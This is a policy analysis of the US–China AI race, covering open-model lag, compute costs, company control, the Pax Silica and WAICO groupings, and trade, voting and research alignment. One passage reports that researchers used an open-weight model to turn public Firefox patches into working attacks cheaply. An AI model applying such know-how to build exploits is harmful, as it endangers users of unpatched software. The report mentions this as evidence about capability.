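Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. It puts the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which the developers could not have seen. Developers can train their models to do well on a public test, or its questions may end up in the training data by accident, so the private tests are probably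 the better guide to how a model would do on new work.

Users who are free to download a model also can't always run it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that the setup Mozilla lists for it uses at least 64 AI chips. Most users therefore rent access from a cloud company, which might be American. Smaller models need less hardware, and the best ones that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

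### Why falling costs leave the lead where it is

Epoch estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost fell much faster. Getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

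Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research showing that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla found a 50-fold fall in cost over three years, or a little under fourfold a year, for models about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Even the slowest of these rates would make today's best AI affordable to most governments fairly soon.

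It is tempting to conclude that the American lead must shrink. But the leader's costs fall too. Heffernan cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, for an estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. Suppose the cost of any given capability falls 13-fold a year. China can then afford what the United States affords today once the cost has fallen 16-fold, and the wait in years is

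log 16 ÷ log 13 ≈ 1.08,

or about 13 months. During those 13 months the United States has been spending its larger budget at the same falling prices, and it has built something that again costs 16 times what China can pay. As long as the gap in compute stays the same, so does the lag.

If costs fell only fourfold a year, the country with less compute would wait two years (log 16 ÷ log 4) to match a capability the leading country already has. A faster fall in costs shortens that wait, but more progress also happens in each month of it. The country with 16 times the compute is therefore just as far ahead at any given time, assuming that each doubling of compute adds a similar amount of capability.

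The Institute for Progress also estimated the gap at about 13 months, using benchmark scores. The close match is partly luck, because Epoch's 13-fold figure is for running models and the calculation requires a figure for training them. The institute thinks distilling American models closes about half of that gap, so it puts the actual American lead at around 6.5 months.

Few other countries should try to build leading models alone. By the same arithmetic, a country with a hundredth of American compute would be nearly two years behind if it trained its own model from scratch, but about four months behind, on Epoch's average, if it downloaded the best Chinese one.

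A gap of a few months matters more for some work than for other work. Many buyers already think cheaper models are good enough. In July 2026, an average task in one set of tests cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Tom's Hardware reports that in August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

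Revenue still goes mainly to the leaders. Closed models earned 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, and six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The newsletter Interconnects attributes this to open models making known tasks very cheap while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

A model six months out of date can also be enough to do harm, because an attacker can use it to break into software that its owner hasn't updated. Epoch's researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

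### Whether the market could become multipolar

A Chatham House paper argues that the AI market may become multipolar. It divides the AI race into three parts: building the most advanced models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding uses for it. Smaller countries have a better chance in the last two.

The paper bases this on four trends. Military spending is helping AI companies grow in places such as Ukraine, Israel and South Korea. American technology companies are working more closely with the US military, which makes foreign customers more wary of them. Governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Finally, investors may lose patience with the enormous cost of leading models, which would shift attention to cheaper ones.

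The first three trends give governments good reasons to want alternatives, but they don't provide the chips. Chatham House points out that Silicon Valley also grew out of military contracts. Those contracts came from the American military during the Cold War, and it seems less likely that Ukrainian or Israeli military spending could do the same for leading models. A collapse in investment could do much more to close the gap, but it hasn't happened yet. According to BCG, capital spending by the top American technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and will probably pass $800 billion in 2026. Chatham House describes its conclusions as speculative.

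BCG is more doubtful about a multipolar market. It scored countries on 19 indicators covering capital, talent, research and models, data, energy, and compute, and found the middle powers, led by the EU, well behind the United States and China. The EU's leading model company, Mistral, has stayed roughly three to ten months behind the best models, but has about 2% of OpenAI's revenue.

BCG also says American and Chinese components are becoming harder to mix, because most software written for Nvidia's chips must be rewritten to run on Huawei's. As each side adapts its models to its own chips, a country that wants to use both will have to pay for the work twice. BCG says companies outside the two countries can mix the technologies for now, and India does so on a large scale. It also lists a few things neither power can easily do without, such as South Korea's fast memory and the processor designs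 of the British company Arm.

Chatham House and BCG may both be right, because they are largely talking about different products. A Ukrainian company could sell the world's best drone software and still run it on American chips. There would then be many strong sellers of AI applications, all dependent on two countries for the underlying technology.

### Companies that governments only partly command

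Companies own the AI capability that national totals attribute to countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Each of the largest of these five owns more than all Chinese companies combined. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its average monthly spending that quarter was about what the US federal government spent on non-defence AI research in all of fiscal year 2025.

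Whether the American government can use this capability depends on how much control it has over the companies. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, then cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern. The government got the outcome it wanted, but Oracle had been ready to supply a large amount of compute to a company from a rival country.

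The Pentagon had more trouble with Anthropic, which did not want the military to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were still using Claude in Iran. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. So far, Washington has found it easier to restrict companies than to make them cooperate.

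Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party firmly controls China's technology companies, and counts this as an advantage for China. The party does seem to have more control. For example, Beijing has kept ByteDance, which was Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, from using Nvidia's advanced chips at home. But ByteDance and Alibaba then applied to buy 1.12 million H200 chips for data centres in South-East Asia, according to ChinaTalk. Either Beijing doesn't mind its companies using American chips abroad, or its control is looser than Segal suggests.

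The companies also compete with each other. Since February 2024 the top place on Epoch's capability index has changed hands 17 times, and a typical model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The American lead is therefore much more durable than any one company's. This competition gives a foreign government some protection against a single company that raises its prices or closes an account, but none against an American export order, which can cover every American company at once.

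### What would settle the disagreement

Those who see a two-sided contest can point out that the United States and China have more than 80% of the compute and do nearly all the training of large models. Those who stress shifting coalitions can reply that anyone can download a model about four months behind the best, so other governments have less need to commit to either side. Those who stress mutual dependence can point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), and that China relies on rented and smuggled American chips for much of its best computing. All three groups can accept these figures, and they disagree mainly about whether building the best AI, using good AI or controlling the parts matters most.

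Compute figures could show whether a third power is emerging. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's compute, Europe about 5% and all other countries besides the United States about 11%, which would leave the United States nearly 70%. If a group of European or Gulf states instead passed China in compute, with chips that their own companies owned, that would seriously weaken the claim that capability is concentrated in two countries. Private test results for the best model from a third country would also help. If Mistral stayed within three or four months of the leaders on those tests, that would show that building strong models takes much less money than the American companies spend.

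The claim could also turn out to be wrong if China falls behind. If Huawei's output does fall to 1% of Nvidia's, and the best Chinese models are more than a year behind by 2028, there would be only one leading AI power. That would affect alliances in ways the two-sided view doesn't cover. Open-weight models would probably lag further too, since most of the best ones are Chinese.

For countries that only want to use AI, the most useful figure would be the share of paid AI work done by models more than six months behind the best. If that share rises, these countries lose little by not building leading models themselves. If customers keep paying for the newest models even when old ones are nearly free, being a few months behind is a serious disadvantage, and access to American models is much more valuable.

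## Which countries joined the American and Chinese AI groups

Since July 2026, governments that cannot build leading models have been able to seek chips, investment or a say in the rules through either an American group or a Chinese one. Hardly any have joined both. This is the best evidence so far for the claim that every other state that matters sides with the United States or China. The strength of this evidence depends on what members promised when they signed and on which countries signed neither group's text.

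### What Pax Silica's members agreed to

Governments that sign the Pax Silica declaration say they want trustworthy supplies of minerals, energy, chips and computing capacity. They also say they want to escape "coercive dependencies", in which another country can threaten them by cutting off something they need. The declaration is not legally binding, but American officials hope members will map their supply chains, invest in projects together and protect sensitive technology in similar ways. In return, according to Reuters, members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. The Philippines, for example, is planning a 4,000-acre industrial zone with the United States, despite protests from farmers' groups.

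Seven countries signed at the launch on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January, India in February, and Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway between March and May. The European Union, Germany and Greece signed on 23 June. Eight more countries joined three days later: Kazakhstan, Portugal and six from Latin America (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay). Italy followed on 31 July, bringing the total to 25 states plus the EU. ITIF also gave a figure of 25 states in August.

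The early members were mostly rich countries with chip companies or money to invest. Some later members contribute much less. Chile has copper and Argentina has lithium, but El Salvador's contribution to the AI supply chain is unclear. By June, Washington seems to have wanted many members as well as useful ones.

Two of the American group's most useful partners have not signed. The Netherlands takes part as a "non-signing partner", though it belongs to the EU, which did sign. Taiwan attends as an observer. Yet both have given up more for the American side than most signatories have. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell its best machines to China, and Taiwan's TSMC needs American permission to make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

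### What WAICO's members agreed to

WAICO looks more formal because its founding text is a treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the treaty as setting up an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk adds that WAICO will help members coordinate their national AI strategies and run joint research and education projects.

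Nothing in these descriptions requires a member to stop buying American chips, but common standards could still favour Chinese companies. For example, if members agreed on a format for connecting hospital software to AI models, and Chinese models were the first to support it, hospitals in member countries would find it easier to buy Chinese models, even without government orders. Pax Silica's aims could clash with WAICO's in cases like this, but this is hypothetical for now because China is still setting up WAICO.

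China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Then 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the total as 38, according to the business news outlet Yicai. WAICO therefore gained only one signatory between the end of July and 9 November. Pax Silica seems to have stopped growing at about the same time.

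Many governments were interested enough to attend China's AI conference in Shanghai but did not sign. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations gathered there the day after the July ceremony, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Some of the 102 were organisations, so the proportion of governments that signed is somewhat higher than 29 in 102, but most of the governments there evidently preferred to wait.

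The countries that did sign gave reasons that have little to do with opposing the United States. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected the country's commitment to AI and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Pakistan's foreign ministry spoke of narrowing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. But Pakistan's membership looks more like taking a side. *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member* (Ijaz, 2026) reports that the government formally backed China's plan for WAICO in May, during the prime minister's visit to China, and had earlier joined a China-backed initiative on national control of AI.

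### Whether the WAICO treaty is in force

A government that signs a treaty usually has to ratify or accept it under its own law and notify the depositary before it is bound by all of the treaty's terms. China is the depositary for WAICO, which means it keeps the treaty's official record. The treaty takes effect once enough governments have taken these steps.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. Guo described China as the first country to approve it and said it would push ahead with getting the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the state news service Vesti reported on 18 November.

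Klerk gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian government decree accepting it, but the date probably applies only to the decree. Many Russian decrees take effect once seven days have passed after publication, and this one was on the official portal by 18 November. The agreement cannot be in force for Russia alone. It could be in force by 26 November only if it needed very few ratifications or if several other governments ratified it within three weeks of China. Most of the 38 countries have probably promised to join an organisation that does not yet legally exist.

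### Counting the members

Sorting the 193 UN member states into one group, both or neither is difficult, mainly because of the EU. The European Commission signed Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU, but only six of its 27 members have also signed for themselves. The table keeps the other 21 separate.

| Position in early December 2026 | Number of states | Large or important examples |
|---|---|---|
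| Signed Pax Silica only | 24 | United States, India, Japan, Germany, Britain, Italy, South Korea |
| Covered only by the EU's signature | 21 | France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands |
| Signed the WAICO agreement only | 37 | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, Ethiopia, Vietnam, South Africa |
| Signed both | 1 | Kazakhstan |
| Signed neither | About 110 | Canada, Mexico, Switzerland |

The claim that only one country belongs to both groups needs checking. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* also names only Kazakhstan, but that doesn't explain why The Astana Times lists Qatar, and some online lists put Singapore in both groups.

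At most six countries besides Kazakhstan could be in both Pax Silica and the Chinese group. The Chinese foreign ministry, RCC, AsiaOne, Xinhua and News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* together name 17 of the Chinese group's 29 founders. Adding the eight countries that signed at the end of July gives 25 of the 38 signatories, and of these only Kazakhstan is certainly in Pax Silica too. AsiaOne reports that ten of the founders were African, so seven of the remaining 13 signatories must be African, and Pax Silica has no African members.

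After Kazakhstan, Qatar is the country most likely to be in both Pax Silica and WAICO, but it would have had to sign up to WAICO in front of the press in Shanghai without Reuters noticing by mid-August or RFE/RL by mid-September. Singapore was still considering its invitation on 9 September, when WAICO already had at least 37 signatories, so it could only be the thirty-eighth. Its signing would be big news because it was one of the seven countries that launched Pax Silica, yet in late October RUSI still counted only Kazakhstan in both groups. The best estimate is that one country is in both, though a second would not change the argument much.

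### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, as did Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Staying out would have set it apart from most of its neighbours, including Russia and China, with which it shares long borders. Kazakhstan also signed Pax Silica, which was unusual for a Central Asian country.

The Times of Central Asia connects both choices with Kazakhstan's "multi-vector" foreign policy of seeking practical relations with competing powers instead of aligning with one. Kazakhstan also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in its capital, Astana. In August it won approval to join a third group, the Digital Cooperation Organization, which five countries set up in 2020 to work on the digital economy outside the traditional blocs, according to Arab News' *Digital Cooperation Organization confirms 8 candidate countries in historic membership expansion*. Because Kazakhstan joins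 so many groups, its membership in any one of them is weak evidence of its loyalties.

The American and Chinese sides offer Kazakhstan different things. This year Kazakhstan signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley", according to Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). China is already a large investor, and in July Xi Jinping met the Kazakh president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, to expand cooperation under China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Kazakhstan can mostly combine these gains, so it is close to the case in which hedging between the two sides is most beneficial.

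Kazakhstan's nuclear industry and location are also useful to the United States. The country mines uranium and makes some of it into nuclear fuel pellets at the Ulba plant. It lies on the Middle Corridor, a trade route that carries Central Asian goods across the Caspian Sea toward Europe without passing through Russia. American officials want to buy fewer minerals from China, and driving Kazakhstan away would make that harder.

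But the United States could put pressure on Kazakhstan without expelling it from any group, because the planned data centres need American chips and Washington can delay or refuse the export licences. Waiting for a licence has already delayed the country's first supercomputer. Expulsion from Pax Silica would matter to Kazakhstan mostly as a sign that the United States might also withhold licences.

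If the pressure becomes too great, Kazakhstan could quietly limit its role in either group. China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement, and Kazakhstan had not ratified it by early November. Kazakhstan could leave the treaty unratified for years, keep sending officials to meetings in Shanghai and tell Washington that it is not a member. It could also stay in Pax Silica while doing very little there. Both groups might then keep Kazakhstan on their lists, so counting signatures would not show which side had won. Dana Masalimova, the former Kazakh diplomat, still thinks the country is in a "very precarious spot".

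### The letter telling partners to choose

The State Department drafted its letter for the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June. They include Pax Silica members and at least eight others. Signatories symbolically agree on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, which is an even lighter commitment than Pax Silica. In the draft, American officials wrote, without naming China, that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

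The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Nobody has since publicly confirmed that it sent the letter, though by October it was telling the Associated Press much the same thing on the record. There is no sign that any country has left either group, or that Washington has removed one.

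The threat may still have deterred governments that had not yet joined a second group. But WAICO's rapid growth ended on 31 July, two weeks before Reuters published the draft, so the letter is unlikely to be the main reason for the slowdown. The governments that found it easy to join had probably all done so by then.

Washington could easily make the threat because only Kazakhstan had to give anything up. The draft is therefore better evidence of what American officials want than of what they would do.

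It also suggests that Pax Silica was not yet a bloc in August. Members of a fixed bloc already know they cannot join the rival one, as East Germany knew it could not join NATO. But a government that wanted only a loose coalition for buying minerals would have no reason to care whether its partners attended meetings in Shanghai. American officials appear to be trying to turn a coalition into a bloc, and it is too early to know whether they will succeed.

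### China's invitations

China, by contrast, has invited the other side's members. In October 2026 Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani news site, cited a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur that China had asked the European Commission to join WAICO. The Commission had just told experts from the EU's member governments about the offer. No EU country belongs to WAICO.

If the Commission accepted, the United States would have to decide whether to exclude the EU from Pax Silica. The EU includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Germany, whose companies make essential parts for ASML's machines, so excluding it would defeat the purpose of a group for securing supply chains. If Washington tolerated the EU's decision, Kazakhstan would be much safer, because Washington could hardly punish Kazakhstan for the same thing. But the Commission has little to gain from accepting. European countries can already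 buy or download Chinese models, and they have a voice in older standards bodies.

The invitation is useful to China even if the Commission refuses. China loses nothing by making it, and a refusal lets Chinese officials say that Europe chose to divide the world. Chinese state media were already making this argument about the American letter. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the trade expert Li Yong, who accuses Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market in two.

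China's open invitation also includes the United States, in principle. In June the Chinese government said that all parties were welcome to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Guo said in November that China hoped more countries would join. There is no public sign of a separate invitation to the United States. Accepting one would be awkward for American officials who have just told their partners that WAICO membership is incompatible with being trusted.

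China may still want to form a bloc despite this openness. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in Fortune that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a powerful network of allies. The side with fewer committed partners gains more from double membership, because each shared member weakens the other side's group more than its own. If WAICO became the larger and more useful group, China might start asking for loyalty as well.

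### Whether the members have taken sides

The lack of overlap between the groups is unlikely to be an accident. If one group of 25 countries and another of 38 were each drawn at random from the UN's 193 members, we would expect about five countries (25 × 38 ÷ 193) to be in both. The chance of an overlap of one or none would be only about 2%.

The groups may offer different things. Togo has no chip industry to bring to Pax Silica, and Japan does not need China's help to train its officials. According to Qi and Yin, China says it will provide 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, all for developing countries. A group for suppliers and a group for countries seeking training would have few members in common even if the groups were not rivals.

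Countries that could benefit from both groups are a better test. Chile, Argentina and the Philippines have minerals or factories that matter for AI, and they could also use cheap Chinese models and training. Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa are in much the same position. The first three joined only Pax Silica, and the other four joined only WAICO. If the groups' purposes alone explained who joined, at least one or two of the seven should be in both. This is only weak support for the fixed bloc model, because Washington presents Pax Silica as a group for trusted countries and may never have given Brazil or Vietnam the choice.

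These countries' choices may also reflect their current governments rather than a lasting alignment. Argentina was about to join BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China and Russia, when Javier Milei took office in December 2023 and turned down the invitation. A different president could move Argentina back toward China about as quickly.

The two-bloc model fits the largest economies fairly well. Of the seven largest, the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Britain have signed Pax Silica, the EU's signature covers France, and China leads WAICO. The countries that control chokepoints in chipmaking are also on the American side, whether or not they have signed. But six of the ten most populous countries are in WAICO (China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia and Ethiopia), and two are in Pax Silica (India and the United States). The other two, Nigeria and Bangladesh,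 are not among the named signatories of either group, though on 1 August Sergio Gor, an American envoy, invited Bangladesh to join Pax Silica.

The 110 or so countries in neither group are a smaller problem for the two-bloc model than you might expect from their number, because most have small markets and make nothing that AI companies would struggle to replace. A few are clearly important, but one of these, Canada, depends so heavily on the American market that it can hardly be called neutral. Saudi Arabia and Turkey would be better examples of large uncommitted countries, but some of WAICO's founders are hard to identify, and either country could be among them.

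India is the strongest case against reading the lists as two blocs. It has more people than any other country, and its market alone could affect whose technology spreads. It signed Pax Silica in February 2026 but remains in BRICS with China and Russia. Its companies still combine American and Chinese AI technology on a large scale, and signing hasn't required them to stop.

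## What trade, votes and research ties show about alignment

Memberships alone don't show which side a country like India is on. Researchers have also measured how well governments get on, how they vote at the United Nations, and which countries their companies trade with and their scientists write papers with. The results fit the bloc model fairly well for diplomatic relations among rich American allies, but badly for trade and research.

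### How well governments get on

*Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan, 2026) scores relations between each of the 193 UN members and 24 major countries from 1960 to 2024. A language model with web search listed the important events between each pair of countries in each year, such as treaties, sanctions and military clashes, and scored each one from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). The database contains 373,020 events.

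*Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (Fan, Wo and Xiang, 2025) extends the method to every pair of countries and lists seven events for the United States and China in 2024. Three have positive scores: a meeting of defence ministers (+4.5), new talks on preventing military incidents at sea (+4) and a visit by the US secretary of state (+3). The other four are American tariffs (−6.5), two sets of measures against Chinese companies (−7 each) and Chinese military exercises around Taiwan (−8). The average is about −2.4, or −0.24 on the final scale from −1 to +1. The published score combines this with the figures for earlier years, whose weight shrinks by 30% a year. If a pair has about the same number of events every year, the latest year makes up 30% of its score.

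Fan then looked for groups of countries that have good and bad relations with the same partners. In 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union were each at the centre of a group, and China was between the two but closer to the American one. In 2024 there was still a tight group around the United States, including Britain, Germany, France, Japan, Australia and South Korea. China and Russia were outside it, India was in between, and Turkey, Brazil and Mexico linked the groups.

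The 1980 map shows the Soviet Union's friends mostly in Eastern Europe, plus Cuba and some allies in Africa and the Middle East. The 2024 map shows China with good relations across sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and Latin America. Most countries in 2024 had positive relations with both China and the United States.

Positive scores are easy to get, though, because governments sign agreements and exchange visits far more often than they impose sanctions, and 83% of the events in Fan's database are cooperative. A country could host American bases, hold a few friendly summits with Chinese leaders and score above zero with both powers. The cooperative share also rose from 76% in the 1980s to 85% in the 2020s, so more countries would now have positive relations with both even if no country's loyalties had changed. The search for groups mostly avoids this problem because it depends on whom a country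 gets on with best and worst, not how friendly it is overall. It is therefore better evidence, and it shows an American bloc of rich allies but no Chinese group to match the Soviet one.

The language model seems to have scored events about as well as people would. Fan had research assistants build their own lists for 200 cases without seeing the model's. Their yearly scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.76 with each other's. The model invented three of 856 events. Missing events are a bigger problem, because 46% of the yearly records for pairs that include a major country contain no events, and the score then drifts toward zero. The records are thinnest for the poorest countries, so some countries that look neutral may just have had little written about them.

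Fan's scores also show that countries can change sides. China and the Soviet Union scored near −0.5 around their 1969 border clashes, while China and Russia now score near +0.7. The score for Iran and the United States fell from about +0.5 to below −0.4 after Iran's 1979 revolution.

### Votes at the United Nations

Many studies of alignment use votes in the UN General Assembly. The usual method places each country on a line according to its voting record and treats countries close together as aligned. Fan and colleagues compared this measure with their own scores and found an average correlation of only 0.06 after the 1960s. India and Pakistan vote alike on postcolonial issues despite having fought several wars, and Greece and Turkey vote alike despite their disputes over Cyprus and the Aegean Sea.

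Votes do contain some information about camps. When Fan and colleagues reduced their scores to the three broadest patterns in who gets on with whom, the correlation with UN votes rose to 0.38. A voting record can therefore help show which camp a country is nearest to, but is a poor guide to how that country treats any one partner.

Fan and colleagues also came close to testing the bloc model directly. If blocs governed relations, one could predict how two countries get on from how each gets on with a few great powers. Using four powers, they found a correlation of 0.10 to 0.30 between predicted and actual relations, depending on the year, which means the prediction explained only 1% to 9% of the differences (the correlation squared). Even a prediction based on relations with every other country explained only about a quarter. But the test gives Paraguay's relations with Laos as much weight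 as Japan's with South Korea, so it is better evidence about the world as a whole than about the countries that matter most for AI.

### Who writes AI research with whom

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The number of joint papers alone would be a misleading measure of research ties, because large countries have many joint papers with everyone. In 2021, for example, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, while Tunisian researchers wrote 52. But France accounted for about 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and only 5% of Italy's.

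To correct for size, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random versions of the world's research network for each year. In each version, countries had on average the same number of partners and joint papers as in reality, but were paired at random. They measured the strength of a tie by how many standard deviations the real number of joint papers was above the random average. They did the same for citations, which show whose work researchers read and use.

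In 2017–2021 the United States had unusually strong research collaboration with 46 countries, and China with 17. The tie between the United States and China has weakened in relative terms since 2000, in both collaboration and citations. The two countries still wrote more joint papers than any other pair, and the number kept rising, but more slowly than their total output would predict.

| Change in AI research ties, 2000–2021 | Countries |
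|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |

Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their security, yet their AI researchers moved toward China. That is hard to explain if countries take the same side in every field. Shared language and short distances may account for part of this shift, at least for Taiwan and Singapore.

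The table shows how ties changed, not how close they are. India, for example, moved away from the United States over these two decades but still works with it more than chance would predict. Some placements also depend on the method. Australia moves toward both powers when Gallo and colleagues use a different statistical correction. A joint paper may involve two professors and no government, so it is weak evidence of what a state would do under pressure.

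### Trade between the two camps

Altman and Bastian (2026), in *DHL Globalization Tracker*, measured trade between an American camp and a Chinese one. They used a list from the research firm Capital Economics. It classes the major European economies, Japan, Australia and Canada as close American allies, and Russia, Iran, Pakistan and many smaller economies as close Chinese ones. The tracker's publisher, the delivery company DHL, makes money when goods cross borders, but Altman and Bastian work at New York University and much of their data comes from public statistics.

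Researchers found that the United States and China have nearly halved their ties with each other. Averaged over trade, investment, information and travel, China's share of America's international flows fell by 48% between 2016 and 2026, while its share of the flows of close American allies fell by only 4%. Those allies now import more from China than before and do more scientific work with it.

The world looks more divided when measured by how much the two camps trade with each other than by how much trade has shifted. *DHL Global Connectedness Tracker March 2026* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) reports that about 12% of world goods trade in 2025 ran between the two camps, along with 3% of international mergers and acquisitions. But the American camp includes most of the world's rich economies, whose companies would mostly buy each other anyway. Over the past decade, only 4–6% of trade and investment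 moved away from rivals. Most of that went to countries with flexible positions, such as India and Vietnam, according to NYU Stern, Altman and Bastian's business school.

*Global Trade Update (April 2026)*, from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, calls such go-betweens "connector economies" and names Cambodia, Egypt, Vietnam and Indonesia. They assemble goods or pass them on while direct trade between the rivals shrinks. If a Vietnamese factory puts $60 of Chinese parts into a $100 router and ships it to California, US trade statistics record a $100 import from Vietnam. Much of the direct trade between China and the US has shifted to indirect routes like this. China's direct share of US imports fell from 22% in 2017 to 14% in 2024, but Altman and Bastian report that the Chinese share of the value inside all US imports fell only slightly.

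Connector countries fit the bloc model poorly because they earn money from both sides and would lose some of it by choosing one. But their position may not be a political decision. Companies moved factories to Vietnam partly to avoid American tariffs on China, and Washington could prevent much of this avoidance by taxing goods according to where their parts come from.

Political relations affect trade. Fan and colleagues estimate that a lasting improvement in relations raises trade between two countries by roughly 22% in the long run, if the improvement is about as large as the decline in US–China relations around 2018. Yet political relations explain only 2.2% of the differences in trade among major economies, slightly less than language differences do. They also estimate that world trade in 2021 was about 5.3% lower than if relations had stayed as they were in 1995. About 45% of that loss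 came from pairs of countries that did not include the United States, China or Russia.

These totals don't separate AI-related goods, such as chips and networking equipment, from other goods. Trade in AI-related goods was 42% higher in value in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and it could divide into camps while most other trade does not. Altman and Bastian give little evidence on this, and it is mixed. American trade has grown with Taiwan and South Korea, which are on the American side of the chip supply chain, but also with Vietnam, which signed the WAICO agreement.

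### Whom Southeast Asians would choose

Every year, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks influential Southeast Asians which power their region should join if it had to choose. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) draws on an online survey of 2,008 officials, business people, researchers, journalists and others in January and February 2026. The institute gives every country equal weight, so Brunei counts as much as Indonesia.

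China led the United States by 52% to 48%. It had also led in 2024, with 50.5% according to Malay Mail (2026), but the United States led in 2025. These are regional averages, and results differ widely between countries, including those that have joined one of the AI groups.

| Country | AI group | Chose China, 2025 | Chose China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Pax Silica | 47.1% | 66.3% |
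| Philippines | Pax Silica | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| Indonesia | WAICO | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Brunei | WAICO | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| Vietnam | WAICO | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Regional average | | 47.7% | 52.0% |

The average moved toward China because of big swings in Timor-Leste and the four countries in the table whose figures rose. In the other six countries, support for the United States rose slightly. Timor-Leste joined the regional average only in 2026, but China would still have led without it, with about 51%.

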